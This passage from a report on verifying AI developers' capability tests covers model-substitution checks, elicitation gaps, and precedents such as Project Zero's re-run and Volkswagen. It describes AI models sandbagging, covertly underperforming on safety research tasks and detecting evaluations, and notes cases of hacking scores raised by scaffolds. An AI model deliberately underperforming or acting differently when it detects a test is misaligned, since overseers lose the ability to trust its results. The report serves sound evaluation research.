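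Gao and colleagues also tried the test on 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed significantly from those of the weights Meta had released. Each check cost less than a dollar. The result shows that the name of a model on a service is weak evidence of what is running, though it doesn't show that any of the companies intended to mislead.

An outsider has no trusted copy of a closed model. It could compare the service's answers with earlier ones, but that would only show whether the service had changed. An enclave could supply trusted reference answers. The test needs 250 answers of up to 50 tokens each, and even Schnabl and colleagues' slow prototype could generate them in about two hours if the enclave could hold the uncompressed model.

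A developer might also recognise the prompts used for checking and send only those to the right model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) makes this harder by using everyday questions that look like ordinary traffic and taking one-token answers. But the developer could still send the hacking tasks to a weaker model, so the outsider needs to check the transcripts from those tasks.

Karvonen and colleagues' method can do this. The outsider and the service agree on a random seed, which fixes the random number *g* that the model adds to each possible token's score *ℓ* at temperature *T*. The model picks the token with the highest total. Afterwards, a trusted copy reads the finished transcript and works out which token, *v*, it would have picked at each point. If the service picked *c*, the discrepancy is

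δ = [*ℓ*(*v*) + *T* × *g*(*v*)] − [*ℓ*(*c*) + *T* × *g*(*c*)]

The discrepancy is zero when the tokens match, and more than 98% of them matched when the service was honest. Rounding causes a few small discrepancies, while a different model causes more and larger ones. The method could distinguish a model compressed to four bits from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Subtler changes took thousands of tokens to detect, and the standard version of the test missed some when the two sides used different GPUs. Reading a transcript is often three to five times faster than writing it, so the check takes less time than a full re-run.

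An outsider could therefore run a large agent test through the developer's service at full speed, then use an enclave to check a random sample of the transcripts against the committed file. The outsider should choose the seeds, because a developer could try many and keep those on which the model fails. The outsider would also need the developer's cooperation, because many checking methods assume access that hosted services don't give, as *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes.

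### A valid signature on a weak test

If the developer had run the invented test in an enclave, every fingerprint would have matched, but 13 flags would still have been missing. A zero-knowledge proof would have the same limit. South and colleagues write that such an attestation "is only as useful as the evaluation itself".

The enclave's signature on the settings and score would still make an exact re-run mostly unnecessary, because the developer couldn't have invented the result or overstated the number of attempts. To find the missing flags, the outsider would have to load its own test code, with a better scaffold and more attempts. Attestable Audits allows this, but using an enclave wouldn't make the outsider's scaffold any better than the developer's.

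## Can outsiders draw out as much capability as the developer can?

An outsider who loads its own test code into an enclave still has to get more out of the model than the developer did. Suppose the model captures 19 flags in the outsider's test, compared with six in the invented log entry. If the answers hadn't leaked and the gap is too large to be luck, this proves that the logged score understated what the model can do. If the model captures six flags again, or only four, it may be incapable of more, or the outsider may also have tested it badly.

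The two outcomes differ in this way because every score is a lower bound. If *M* is the highest score the model could reach, *D* the developer's score and *O* the outsider's, then

*M* ≥ max(*D*, *O*)

If *O* is higher than *D*, the elicitation gap is at least *O* − *D*. Otherwise, the outsider hasn't raised the lower bound.

A failed search is still evidence if the outsider is good at finding gaps. Suppose that half of all such logs hide a gap, and that the outsider finds a real gap with probability *q* and never reports a false one. If it finds nothing, the chance that the log hides a gap is

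(1 − *q*) / (2 − *q*)

If the chance of a gap is 50% before the check and the outsider finds none, the chance that one exists falls to 9% for an outsider who finds nine gaps in ten, 33% for one who finds half of them, and only 44% for one who finds one in five. A developer with something to hide would therefore benefit from choosing weak testers or giving strong ones poor access.

### What each side brings

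| | Developer | Outsider | What would narrow the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the model | Knows how it trained the model and which settings suit it | Has the documentation and whatever the developer tells it | The developer hands over its best scaffold and settings |
| Time | Can start while the model is still training | May have to finish before a release date that the developer sets | Earlier access, or testing that continues after release |
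| Compute | Runs its own hardware | Pays for its own, or depends on the developer's | An agreed token allowance |
| Fine-tuning | Can train any version | Needs permission if the model is closed | Fine-tuning through the developer's service or in an enclave |
| Version without refusals | Can make one | Has to ask for one | The developer commits to this version and supplies it |
| Specialist skill | Knows its own model, but may have few hackers or virologists | May employ specialists | Both sides share transcripts and prompts |

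The developer may have settings that nobody else can use. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes changes that OpenAI made to its published results for GPT-6 Astra and older models after Astra's launch in September 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a hacking benchmark, ExploitBench, went from 5.5% to 11.5%. The higher figure came from a reasoning level that OpenAI doesn't sell, so an outsider using the commercial service couldn't have reached it that way. (OpenAI said it was looking into restoring the lower one.)

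It is harder to say how much time outsiders get because, as Staufer and colleagues found, most reports give little information about the testers' resources. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) does give hours, but for an experiment. The researchers allowed a team of three or four people 160 person-hours to examine five models, and later another 80, to imitate the time pressure of a real testing exercise. The first stage works out at 40 to 53 hours per person, or little more than a week's work.

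Outsiders don't always have to match the developer. Redwood Research's argument about red teams implies that outsiders who want to show that a lone criminal couldn't get 16 flags out of the model only have to be better at getting flags than the criminal would be. Being better than a lone criminal isn't enough if the weights are public, because no team can stand in for everyone who does machine-learning research. For models that stay on the developer's servers, Redwood Research suggests repeating the tests as methods improve.

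To judge whether the developer tested as well as it could have, an outsider probably needs to be about as good as the developer at drawing out a model's capabilities.

### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. A model's score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. The benchmark has produced the clearest recent example of how a developer's own settings can raise a model's score, although it isn't a test of dangerous capabilities.

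ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's results in two harnesses. In the standard harness, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model decide which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses the features OpenAI designed for managing context, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compact long conversations.

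| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

Astra's best score was 62.7% in the standard harness, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9% in the other harness, at about $19,000. Spending more in the standard harness would not have closed the gap, since the most expensive run of all cost nearly $50,000 and scored 35.2%. With OpenAI's features on and reasoning off, Astra still scored 34 points higher than its best result in the standard harness.

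OpenAI had found the cause two months earlier with an older model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again at each move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

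These settings are documented features that any customer can use, and an outsider trying to get the highest possible score could have turned them on. ARC Prize was instead trying to compare companies' models on equal terms. A government body that puts every model through one standard scaffold has the same aim, and its scores are good for ranking models but weak evidence of what any one model can't do.

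OpenAI investigated Sol's low score because it was puzzled by the result and had good reason to want a higher one. In a test of hacking ability, a developer has the opposite incentive, because a low score spares it extra safeguards. It could notice the same mistake in an outsider's harness and say nothing. The rules for a re-run should therefore require the developer to state the settings under which its model does best. If the outsider runs the weights in an enclave, it will probably also need the developer's software for these features, because they are part of the service, not the model file.

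Some evidence suggests that outsiders can build strong harnesses themselves. According to The Next Web, Nvidia built one that took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level. The lower score came from ARC Prize's own testing, which used a deliberately plain set-up, so the improvement doesn't show that Nvidia outdid Anthropic. Nvidia also has far more money and engineers than most groups that might check a safety test.

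### How far academic tests trail

*Frontier Lag*, an audit by Gringras and Salahshoor, measures how far the models tested in academic papers lag behind the best available ones. A search of OpenAlex, a database of research papers, returned 112,303 records from January 2022 to April 2026. From their titles and abstracts, a language model selected 18,574 papers that tested named models on tasks in medicine, law, coding, education, science or other applied fields. The audit then compared the best model in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of testing, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score and puts GPT-5 at 150.

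The median paper was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about 4 points a year. Among the 8,775 papers from 2025, 810 tested no model better than GPT-3.5, which dates from 2022, though for many of these the version is an assumption because the paper named only "ChatGPT".

The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text gave a test date, and for the rest the audit used a date 180 days before publication. The median gap falls to 3.83 points if the assumed delay is a full year and rises to 14.84 if it is zero. In the 746 papers that gave a test date and a model with a score on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points.

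Most of this lag wouldn't affect a re-run, because an outsider who tests a committed file can't choose an older model by mistake. Outdated methods could still affect it, but the audit could only examine the methods that papers disclosed. Of the papers that tested models capable of using tools, 5.6% reported whether the model had access to any. Only 36 of 3,052 papers reported every setting that applied, although the share rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3% in 2026.

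Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how the effects of weak methods might add up. They start from Claude Opus 4.6's 80.8% on SWE-Bench-Verified and remove nine advantages one at a time, including reasoning, tools and a good scaffold, ending at 9.9%. The illustration is rough because only three of the nine steps come from direct comparisons on that benchmark, and all three also involve a switch to an older model.

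The audit covers academic papers, not specialist evaluators such as UK AISI or METR, whose job is to test new models. The audit is a reason to ask who did a re-run, and with what methods, before relying on a matching score.

### Sorting the failures

An outsider can also find fault with a test without getting a higher score. In 2024, METR published guidelines for estimating what a model could do with moderate further effort, without making all of that effort.

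Testers start with basic elicitation. They fine-tune the model to follow instructions and use tools, and give it their best scaffold, which includes at least step-by-step reasoning, a command line and some way of handling long tasks. If they have several versions of the model or scaffold, they use the one that scores highest. They then practise on one set of tasks, keep another for the real test, and sort the failures by how easy they would be to fix.

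| Kind of failure | Example | What testers do |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious: easy to fix, and the fix works on nearly any task | The model refuses, or the scaffold cuts off part of the instructions | Fix it and run the task again, or count the run as a success |
| Tradeoff: easy to fix on one kind of task, but the fix may do harm on others | The model checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or try to fix it on the practice tasks and accept what remains |
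| Real: no obvious fix | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea | Try to fix it on the practice tasks, then let it stand |

In the invented log entry, five of the failures were refusals, which count as spurious. Treating them as successes raises the score from six to 11. Another 17 runs hit the token limit. The guidelines list a wrongly set limit among the bugs to fix, though a run that wasted its tokens on excessive checking would count as a tradeoff. If at least five of the 17 were spurious, the score would reach the threshold of 16. An outsider could work this out from the transcripts alone. This would show that the test gave no good reason to think the model can't capture 16 flags, though it wouldn't prove that the model can.

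A safety margin allows for improvements that the testers didn't make. The testers declare that they know of no easy way to raise the score dramatically, and that their margin covers what further elicitation might add. The invented entry has no margin. The largest difference between scaffolds in Starace's study was 28 points, which would be 11 flags on this test. Adding 11 to the logged six gives 17, so a developer using a margin of that size couldn't have concluded that the model was safely below the threshold.

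METR also recommends trying the whole procedure on a reference model first, to see whether the score is about what one would expect. This would help with the asymmetry by giving some idea of *q*. An outsider could begin with a public model whose best score on similar tasks is well known. If the outsider fell far short of that score, its failure to find a gap in the developer's log would be little reassurance.

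METR's guidelines were a first attempt. METR said it hadn't yet carried out a full evaluation this way, and described its advice as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". No single document seems to have replaced the guidelines. STREAM covers what developers should report about elicitation rather than how to do it, and OpenAI's 2026 playbook covers some of the same ground for outside testers.

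### When the model does less than it can

A model that underperforms of its own accord in the developer's test would probably also underperform in an outside re-run, so the two scores would match.

Fine-tuning is the most promising remedy so far. In the experiment by Taylor and colleagues, two of the five models did worse on some tests than they were able to. Fine-tuning them on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored both to full performance. Training them not to refuse didn't work, and neither did training them on demonstrations from other kinds of test. For the invented test, an outsider could write out the solution to one exercise, train the model on it, and run the other 39.

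The same fine-tuning sometimes raised the scores of models that weren't sandbagging, so a higher score afterwards doesn't show that a model was sandbagging. It does show that the first score understated what attackers could get from the model if they can fine-tune it. Taylor and colleagues warn that their artificial examples may be easier to fix than a model that sandbags without being made to. They also used only questions with clear right answers, whereas hacking a network is a much longer and more open-ended task.

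Redwood Research describes more ordinary ways for fine-tuning to fail. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts, so training them to work like the humans might limit their performance. Training tasks are also hard to choose, because the model may learn a new skill from tasks that are very close to the test, while training on tasks that are too different may not carry over.

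Models are also increasingly able to detect tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) discusses this problem for tests of whether models behave as intended. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI says that each generation gets better at detecting tests, and that test results may overstate or understate how often a model will misbehave in real use. Models detect tests from made-up data, inconsistent replies from tools, and obstacles that look designed to provoke them. A practice network that an outsider built in a hurry might be easier to recognise as a test than the developer's.

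Models don't always look better in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six OpenAI models responded to warnings in a test and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 points according to Infobae. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it correctly what the test measured raised its score, and telling it incorrectly lowered it. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, and the study measured behaviour rather than capability. If capability tests work similarly, two testers could get different scores from the same model just because their prompts suggest different purposes.

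A result closer to capability appears in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, where the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme when coding tasks mentioned safety research, and about 16% when otherwise matched tasks mentioned capabilities research. Telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by half. Marcus Williams, an OpenAI researcher, said there was no evidence that Astra was acting strategically, and that it may find such tasks dubious but not want to refuse openly. In most of the work sessions where OpenAI first noticed the problem, Astra's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do less. A safety tester could therefore get a low score because it truthfully said who it was, and find nothing in the transcripts to explain the score.

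Developers don't yet measure well how noticing a test affects a model's behaviour. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 showed signs that the model had noticed a test and let this shape a real choice, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. Anthropic gave little indication of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

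An outsider who can't tell whether a model is holding back can decline to confirm the developer's result. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* reports that Apollo Research, when it tested Claude Opus 4.6, gave the model's strong awareness of testing as a reason it couldn't properly assess the model's alignment. A report on a re-run that again finds six flags could end with a similar statement and list the hours, tokens and access the outsider had.

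## Have outside re-tests exposed weak or rigged tests before?

Outsiders have retested AI models and got far higher scores than those first published, in the best-documented case using the same model on the same tasks. None of the AI cases below shows that anyone tested badly on purpose. The clearest precedents for deliberate cheating come from the car and drug industries.

### Gaps that Anthropic found in its own tests

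In October 2024, Anthropic itself admitted weaknesses in its testing when it first reviewed how well it had followed its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) lists several lapses. The company had finished one set of evaluations three days late and had been unclear about how to record changes to some placeholder tests. It also thought it could have got "slightly better model performance" in some evaluations with standard techniques such as chain-of-thought, which lets the model reason in writing before it answers, and best-of-N, which generates several answers and keeps the best. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk because its tests still showed the models were far enough from the thresholds.

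In the updated policy, Anthropic also wrote, "we believe the risk of substantial under-elicitation is low". *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical commentary, rejects this. It cites a blunter version of the admission, in which Anthropic wrote that some evaluations "lacked some basic elicitation techniques", and the company's earlier report on Claude 3, whose evaluators expected that they had "substantially under-elicited" the model. In the discussion below the commentary, an Anthropic employee who had worked on the policy agreed that there had been significant under-elicitation, but wrote that the thresholds were distant enough that crossing them was unlikely even with better elicitation.

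The employee's version is easier to believe than the policy's, but it is a different claim. It concerns the risk of crossing a threshold, not how much capability the tests missed. The critic agreed that a crossing was unlikely in that round of tests.

Whether the thresholds were distant depends on how much the scores could have risen with better elicitation. Anthropic's teams had roughly estimated a 30% chance that three more months of elicitation work, with no further pretraining, would take Claude 3 past the company's warning line for autonomous replication. They gave the same chance for at least one of the warning lines on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 5% for cyberattacks. Anthropic had set these lines below the real thresholds as a buffer, so crossing one wouldn't have meant the model was dangerous. The estimates were informal, and one contributor was thinking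 of the next round's lines, not the current ones. Still, most readers would take "minimal risk" to mean less than a 30% chance of reaching the buffer.

This looks like honest under-elicitation. Anthropic searched for the lapses itself and published them. A company that had weakened its tests on purpose would have had little reason to do that. But an outsider who repeated the tests exactly would have left out the same techniques. Neither the announcement nor the commentary gives the number of points those techniques would have added, so readers can't tell whether "slightly" or "significant" is more accurate, though a stronger re-run could have settled it.

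### One model, first 0.05 and then 1.00

The best example of a stronger re-run began with a test from Meta. In *CYBERSECEVAL 2*, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024) generated small programs of about 100 lines with planted security flaws and asked models, including Meta's own Llama models and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, to exploit the flaws. None did very well, and the researchers concluded that such models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states".

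Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024) of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws in software, re-ran two groups of these tests. In the first group, the model has to cause a buffer overflow by sending a program more data than it has set aside room for, so that the excess spills into neighbouring memory. An input that changes the neighbouring value scores 0.5, and one that changes it to the required value scores 1. In the second group, called advanced memory corruption, the model scores 1 if it crashes the program and 0 if it doesn't.

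Meta gave the model a program's source code and asked for a single answer, the input that would break the program. The model could not write out any reasoning, run the program or revise an answer that was nearly right. Meta asked each question several times and averaged the scores.

Glazunov and Brand thought this made the tasks unrealistically hard, because human researchers make a guess, test it and revise it. Their scaffold, Naptime, gave the model a tool for browsing the code, a Python interpreter, a debugger and up to 16 steps per trajectory. It also checked automatically whether an input worked, so a task counted as solved if any of up to 20 trajectories succeeded.

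Before using Naptime, they repeated Meta's prompt to see whether they could reproduce the published scores. For GPT-4 Turbo they roughly could.

| GPT-4 Turbo | Published by Meta | Meta's prompt repeated, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Advanced memory corruption | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.42 (better crash detection) | 0.36 | 0.76 |
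| Advanced memory corruption, faulty tasks repaired | None | 0.12 | 0.32 (better crash detection) | 0.32 | 0.55 |

Repeating Meta's tests confirmed that it had reported its results accurately, so an outsider who stopped there would have found nothing wrong. Changing the method then raised the buffer overflow score from almost zero to the maximum.

On those tasks, most of the gain came from the tools. A single attempt with Naptime scored 0.71, while 20 attempts with Meta's prompt scored only 0.20. Every success with Meta's prompt earned only half credit, so Glazunov and Brand expected that score to level off around 0.50 however many times the model tried.

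On the memory corruption tasks, it took several changes together to raise the score substantially. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.12 on the repaired tasks with the original set-up, and 0.26 after the addition of a program that makes memory errors crash more reliably. With that program in place, it scored 0.32 with 20 attempts but without Naptime's tools, and also 0.32 with the tools but only one attempt. With both 20 attempts and the tools, it scored 0.55. An outsider who tried only more attempts, or only better tools, would have missed most of the rise from 0.26 to 0.55.

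The repairs matter because an outsider can also overstate a gap. Some of Meta's programs had a check that made them crash on any unexpected character, so a model could succeed without finding the planted flaw. With that check removed, Naptime's score fell from 0.76 to 0.55. Project Zero's summary also gives the improvement as 0.24 to 0.76, but 0.24 was the previous top score for any model, not GPT-4 Turbo's.

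Better methods helped some models more than others. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.21 on the buffer overflow tasks after 20 attempts with Naptime and 0.19 with Meta's prompt. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.26 with Naptime, but as much as 0.72 after the testers added one sentence to the prompt telling it to find and exploit a vulnerability. If the log had omitted the exact wording of the prompt, readers could not have seen that this sentence made a difference of up to 46 points.

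Nothing in this case suggests that Meta wanted a low score. It published its code and tasks, which made the re-run possible, and a low score for OpenAI's model didn't exempt Meta from any safeguards. Meta did have a stake in how its own Llama models performed, but Project Zero didn't re-run the tests on those.

The re-run showed that the scores were poor evidence for Meta's broader conclusion, but that conclusion may still have been right. Glazunov and Brand thought that models needed substantial progress before they could help working security researchers much, because real software isn't guaranteed to contain a bug to find.

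### A comparison that changed the model

A second case from 2024 is less dramatic than it often looks. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reports a 95% solve rate on InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 hacking exercises at about high-school level, where Google DeepMind had reported 29%. The team works at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities.

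But the two groups tested different models. DeepMind's figure comes from Gemini 1.0, while Palisade used OpenAI's GPT-4o, with o1-preview to write the plans. The tasks differed slightly as well. DeepMind's result was 24 of 81 and Palisade's was 81 of 85, since each had dropped some exercises. (Palisade lists 22 that DeepMind dropped, which would leave 78, so even the number of tasks is a little uncertain.)

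*Gemini* (2023), Google's own report, says the stronger Gemini models could solve entry-level challenges, but all the models struggled with challenges that needed longer exploration and planning. *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (2024) notes that Gemini Ultra 1.0 did only slightly better on InterCode-CTF than Lemur-70B-Chat, an open model from Salesforce. Those results could reflect a weak model, a weak scaffold or both. Palisade never ran Gemini 1.0, so its test can't show which explanation is right, and the jump from 29% to 95% is not an elicitation gap.

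Two other comparisons in the paper do hold the model constant, at least by name.

| Comparison | Lower score | Higher score | Same model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind against Palisade | Gemini 1.0: 24 of 81 | GPT-4o with o1-preview: 81 of 85 | No |
| The benchmark's creators against Palisade | GPT-4: 40 of 100 | GPT-4, ten attempts: 53 of 85 | Yes, though the version may differ |
| Palisade's first scaffold against its later one | GPT-4o: 26 of 85 | GPT-4o in a ReAct loop: 83% | Yes |

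The GPT-4 comparison is the only one of the three in which outsiders clearly raised someone else's published score. Turtayev and colleagues solved 40 exercises with one attempt per task, as many as the benchmark's creators had solved from a larger set. With ten attempts per task, they solved 53.

The GPT-4o comparison shows a larger gap, but Palisade produced both scores. Its first scaffold allowed ten actions per task, kept only the last five in its history, and cut each result to 500 characters. Agents often found the flag but ran out of turns before submitting it. With this scaffold, GPT-4o solved 30% of the tasks in one attempt and 50% in ten. Palisade then gave the model the full history, longer results, more reliable command formatting and the software tools it had been trying to use. With these changes, GPT-4o solved 83% in a ReAct loop.

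Palisade also removed the improvements from its best scaffold one at a time. Cutting the turns from 30 to ten lost four of the 81 solved tasks, and removing the extra software or the planning step lost three each. The largest loss from a change to the settings was eight tasks, when Palisade went back to the old way of reading the model's commands. Each omission looks minor by itself, but the first scaffold lacked nearly all of these features and solved only 26 tasks. A developer could therefore defend each setting in the log of a weak test as making little difference, and could be right about each one taken alone.

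Leaked answers could explain some of the high scores. To check, Palisade asked its agent to submit flags without solving the exercises, and the agent got nine right. If the 81 solved tasks included all nine, removing them would leave 72 of 76, still 95%. But the agent also sometimes submitted a flag that belonged to a different exercise, and the researchers could not rule out that the models had seen part of the benchmark in training. A new scaffold can't make a model memorise answers, but it could make memorised answers easier to submit, so the gap between 30% and 83% may overstate the gain in hacking skill.

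Nobody showed that Gemini 1.0 could have done much better, so DeepMind's motives are not at issue. But Palisade's researchers improved the score within weeks using well-known methods, so any developer could have done the same at the time.

### GPT-5 in a company's own agent

In *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*, De Moor and Ziegler (August 2025) contrast OpenAI's modest launch assessment of GPT-5's hacking ability with the model's performance in their company's product. The company, XBOW, sells an AI agent that attacks customers' systems, with permission, to find weaknesses. They report that GPT-5 performed as expected in isolation, but that their agent did twice as well with it and found far more working attacks.

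The doubling is an improvement in XBOW's agent, not in the score that OpenAI published. *GPT-5 is massively better at offensive cybersecurity (hacking & pen testing)* (Kellogg, 2025) describes a chart of success rates on XBOW's internal benchmark, not OpenAI's tasks. The agent succeeded just under 60% of the time with Claude Opus 4.1 and about 85% with GPT-5. The chart therefore compares different models in the same scaffold and doesn't show an elicitation gap.

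XBOW also had an interest in showing that a model can do more with its product than on its own. Its claim is plausible, given how much Naptime's tools helped GPT-4 Turbo, and it was a good reason for someone to run OpenAI's tasks with a specialist scaffold. But it doesn't establish that OpenAI under-elicited the model, let alone deliberately.

Project Zero and Palisade could do their tests without a developer's private log or a committed file because the tasks were public and anyone could pay to use the models. But much of a developer's dangerous-capability testing uses unpublished tasks and model versions that customers can't access, and outsiders couldn't re-run those tests without the developer's help.

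### Diesel cars that recognised the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed the official American emissions test and would have passed however often a regulator repeated it. During the test, the car ran on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed pattern of speeds. Software in the car detected the test from signs such as the steering wheel's position, the speed and how long the engine had been running. It turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and turned them down on the road.

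Researchers at West Virginia University measured the emissions of diesel cars while driving them on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation that paid for the work, had hoped to show that American diesels were clean. In results published in May 2014, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had met the limit in a California laboratory. A BMW tested with the same equipment mostly stayed within the limit, so faulty instruments were an unlikely explanation.

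The road results showed a gap but not its cause. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and recalled the cars for a software update. California's Air Resources Board then tested updated cars. It also designed a laboratory test that repeatedly ran one part of the official cycle, and emissions climbed as the test went on. In September 2015, with regulators refusing to approve its next models, Volkswagen admitted that it had installed software to cheat emissions tests. It pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States in 2017.

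The logic of the re-run applies to AI too, because only a change of conditions exposed the misleading result. An outside tester could use a well-understood reference model for comparison, as the Volkswagen study used the BMW. Even with a gap of 35 times the limit, Volkswagen could still offer an innocent explanation. It confessed sixteen months after the study was published, and only after regulators withheld something it wanted.

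The comparison with Volkswagen is limited because its deception was in the car, where investigators could find software that had no good reason to be there. In the invented log entry, the weakness lies in ordinary test settings, such as one attempt per task. The closer AI counterpart to Volkswagen is a developer that trains its model to do badly whenever it recognises an evaluation. Re-testing with a larger budget might not expose that if the model could still tell it was being tested.

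Access and measurement were also easier for cars. The researchers could get a Jetta without asking Volkswagen, and they could directly measure the pollution that the law limits. An outside tester needs the developer's permission to check an unreleased AI model, and even with full access can measure only its performance on proxy tasks.

### Samples from generic drug trials

American drug regulation provides a precedent for keeping what was tested. The maker of a generic drug normally has to show that its product is bioequivalent to the brand-name drug, meaning that the active ingredient reaches the bloodstream at about the same rate and in about the same amount. In a typical study, volunteers take both products at different times and a laboratory compares the levels of the ingredient in their blood.

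In the late 1980s, investigators found that some drug companies had cheated by swapping the product used in tests. Vitarine Pharmaceuticals had the brand-name drug Dyazide tested in place of its own copy, so even if the laboratory's measurements were genuine, they compared Dyazide with itself.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) responded with rules on reserve samples, first issued in 1990. Under 21 CFR 320.38 and a companion section on bioequivalence studies, whoever carries out the study has to keep samples of both products, normally for at least five years after approval. They have to store the samples separately, restrict access to them, and make sure they can be traced to the study. FDA inspectors can collect the samples and check whether the product in the study was the one in the application. In its guidance, the FDA also asks the laboratory to pick the reserve samples at random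 from the supply it received, and not to send them back to the manufacturer for storage.

A committed model file serves the same purpose, and in some ways works better because it can be copied and run any number of times, whereas a pill degrades and each analysis uses some of it up. The drug rules are stronger on custody. When an independent laboratory runs the study, it keeps the samples, so the company seeking approval can't replace or destroy them. An AI developer usually runs its own tests and holds every copy of the model, so it could delete them all.

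Reserve samples show which product the laboratory tested, not whether the study was sound, so they would not have helped expose the invented log entry.

Drug regulators deal with weak studies differently, by counting an imprecise result against the applicant. To be judged bioequivalent to the original drug, a generic must usually have a 90% confidence interval for the ratio between the two products that lies entirely between 80% and 125%. A study with too few volunteers gives a wide interval and will probably fail, even if the products are identical. A generic drug company therefore has a reason to run a large enough study, whereas an AI developer that wants to stay below a capability threshold can benefit from a poor test.

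Copying the confidence interval into AI rules would not reverse that incentive. For a score of six flags out of 40, the top of the 95% interval is about 30%, still below the threshold of 40% (16 flags), because the interval accounts for luck but not for poor elicitation. A closer equivalent would count every uninformative failure as a possible success, much as METR's guidelines do with refusals. With 22 such failures, the developer could claim only that the model's score was between six and 28 flags, and would have to test the model properly before claiming that it was below the threshold.

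## How could a deliberately weak test be told from an honest one?

A higher score on a re-run shows that the first test missed something, but testers can miss things by honest mistake. Project Zero raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on Meta's test from 0.05 to 1.00, and nothing suggested that Meta had wanted the score to be low.

An outside re-run may score higher than the developer's test because it used a method that didn't exist when the developer ran its test. *The Elicitation Game*, a study of ways to bring out hidden abilities, notes that people have drawn latent capabilities out of models, sometimes long after release.

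Evaluators also make mistakes when they have no reason to keep scores below a threshold. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a review of 445 AI evaluations, which found that papers often used weak scoring metrics and claimed more than their evidence supported. Gringras and Salahshoor say they don't accuse anyone of bad faith in their audit of academic papers. The model may also have been sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), as some models did in experiments that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions.

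Even a large gap between two competent organisations' results is hard to interpret. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) compares two scores for Claude Sonnet 3.6 on the same RE-Bench research tasks. Anthropic got 0.21, and METR had earlier got 0.51. The next model, Sonnet 3.7, scored 0.24 in Anthropic's test, so changing the tester made ten times as much difference as changing the model. Anthropic warned that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's. A smaller budget, a worse scaffold or a different set-up could explain the gap without anyone having wanted a low score.

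### What a competent team could have done on the day

It is fairer to compare the developer's score with the score a competent team could have reached using the methods and reasonable resources available on the date of the test. Those methods include any that only the developer knew about, because it could have used them.

*Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a collection of good practice, recommends giving the model tools, allowing many attempts where the risk model justifies them, and reading transcripts to find and fix spurious failures. The post describes its advice as nothing new, and METR's 2024 guidelines recommend much the same. For the invented test of 4 March, the standard would include compaction and a version of the model without refusals, plus ten attempts if the imagined attacker can retry. It wouldn't include a scaffold published in June, even if it captured 25 flags.

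Hindsight makes this standard hard to apply, because a method looks obvious once someone has shown that it works. Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, which helps most models, but PaLM, a Google model, often did worse with it. A team that left the technique out of its tests of PaLM might have been right to do so.

Outsiders could reduce the hindsight by giving several teams the methods of the time and the developer's staff hours, without telling them the logged score or what worked later. If the developer was an ordinary honest team, its score is as likely to take any place in the ranking as another. The chance that it comes last against *m* other teams is

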